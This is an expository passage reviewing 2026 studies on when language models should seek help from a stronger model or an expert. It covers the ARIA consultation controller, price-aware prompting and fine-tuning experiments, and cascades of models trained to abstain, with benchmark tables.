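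*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter et al., 2026) trains a small controller, ARIA, to decide when a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, should consult Gemini 3.1 Pro during a long task. Only the controller is trained, and both language models stay unchanged. ARIA makes this decision at certain points, such as before a new step, after stalled progress or just before delivery, and can consult Gemini 3.1 Pro at most four times per task.

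The controller learns from a table. It distinguishes 24 situations by how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether it has already consulted the advisor. Training works as follows:

1. The controller attempts a task, usually making the choice with the higher recorded value and sometimes choosing at random.
2. When the task ends, each choice receives a return of 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a fixed price for that consultation and every later one.
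3. The table stores the average return for each choice in each situation. After training, the controller always makes the choice with the higher average, and stays silent if the two are equal.

This is tabular value learning, not a policy gradient. It does not group rollouts or divide by a standard deviation, so the price keeps the size the developer chose. The random choices also keep the controller trying both options during training.

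Many value-learning methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. Sowietzki and colleagues do not, because the penalty for a consultation is immediate while the reward for success comes only at the end. Suppose a consultation carries a penalty of 0.05 and raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. Without discounting, that increase is worth 0.10 at any step. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 0.09 one step before the end but only 0.035 ten steps before the end, which is less than the penalty. Discounting would therefore teach the controller to delay consultations that are just as useful early on.

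These are the results on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs. FrugalGPT and RouteLLM are earlier methods that choose a model for the whole task.

| System | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| FrugalGPT | 31.3% | $22.61 |
| RouteLLM | 30.0% | $25.03 |
| ARIA | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Stronger model alone | 62.0% | $45.90 |

ARIA closed 68% of the gap between the two models on these tasks, 44% on a set of terminal tasks, and 81% on customer service tasks. It also had a better trade-off between success and cost than consulting about equally often at random points, which suggests the timing of consultations matters.

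Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, found less benefit from timing calls in classic reinforcement learning. They trained agents in simple grid worlds with advice from language models of at most 7 billion parameters. Their controller calls the model only if a cautious estimate of the advice's value exceeds its price. On one of two tasks, it slightly outperformed an agent that never called the model, and it made over 97% fewer calls than one that always did. But making the same number of calls early in each episode worked about as well. Always calling the model was worse than never calling it, because mistaken advice overrode a policy that was improving by itself. These results may not apply to stronger advisors.

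### Stating the price in a prompt

A developer could also tell the model the penalty for asking for help and let it work out whether to ask. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open-weight models with 2,291 multiple-choice questions. The prompts used 54 combinations of the expert's accuracy, a fixed penalty for asking and a penalty for waiting. A correct answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned 0.

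At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer earned at most −0.5, while a wrong answer of the model's own earned 0. Asking was therefore always a mistake, yet the models asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. Introducing a penalty of 0.1 made four of the models ask 12 to 14 percentage points more often. When there was no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the rate of asking by less than six percentage points, although it should have risen by 42 to 72. In a wider test of 46 models at the highest penalty, 16 clearly asked more than half the time, while 18 did not clearly exceed 5%.

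The models asked more often when they were less confident. Their main failure was in combining that confidence with the stated numbers. In a test that used only numbers, all seven models almost always picked the larger of two numbers, but when given accuracies and costs, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, this rose to between 83.4% and 99.7%. But adding such scores to real questions made the models' own answers less accurate.

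You et al. then fine-tuned three of the models on decisions with varying prices, using three training objectives. Regret, the average number of points lost by not choosing the better option, fell by 59% to 87% on new questions, from 0.100–0.129 to 0.016–0.041. But the models became less consistent across offers of equal value. For example, an expert with 80% accuracy at a cost of 0.1 and one with 90% accuracy at a cost of 0.2 are both worth 0.7, so a model should treat them alike. The measure of inconsistency across such offers rose from 0.05–0.10 to 0.11–0.31.

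The rise is less worrying than it sounds, since a model that ignores prices is perfectly consistent. But it suggests that the models learned to respond to familiar combinations of numbers without reliably calculating what an offer is worth. One of them, SmolLM3-3B, also did worse than before training when waiting costs exceeded those used in training.

Training on prices therefore changes decisions much more than stating them does. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same for error penalties. A program outside the model can apply the formula exactly. In experiments by You and colleagues, such a program chose between fixed answers from a model and an expert, and earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices did. A rule that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question did just as well, so the gain came from applying the prices correctly,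 not from knowing which questions were hard. A program could also use a better estimate of when help is necessary. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu (2026) found that models often misjudge their need for a tool, and that small predictors trained on a model's internal state made better decisions for most of the open models tested.

### Passing abstained questions to another model

A model trained to abstain already signals when it needs help, so a program can pass on the questions it declines. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with the models from their penalty sweep. The program first asks the most cautious model, trained with an error penalty of 10, and moves on to those trained with penalties of 5, 2, 1 and 0. It returns the first answer it gets. On MATH, the results were:

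| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Queries per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without a penalty | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 1 |
| First four models in turn | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| All five models in turn | 90.0% | 10.0% | about 0% | 1.58 |
| Majority vote of 16 answers | 91.1% | n/a | n/a | 16 |

The chain of four gave as many correct answers as the single model and about 40% fewer wrong ones, but used 50% more queries. The fifth model answered nearly all the remaining problems but got only about a third of them right, so leaving it out would be better at an error penalty of 1. On the Knights & Knaves puzzles, the full chain reached 88.1% with 2.2 queries per puzzle, compared with 84% for the model trained without a penalty.

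When a model abstains, the program can also query the same model again. On the puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% to 92.5% correct when it was allowed up to 64 tries. On MATH, it reached 90.3% with up to 16 tries and needed only 1.43 on average.

All five models started from the same base model, so in this experiment a later model was more willing to answer but not more capable. The training reward for abstaining should change if the chain ends with a stronger model. A reward of 0 is right if the question then goes unanswered. But suppose the next model answers 90% of the declined questions correctly, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point, and each call to that model is penalized by 0.2. Passing a question on is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Setting the abstention reward to 0.6 raises the answer threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, and the first model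 should decline many questions that it would otherwise answer.
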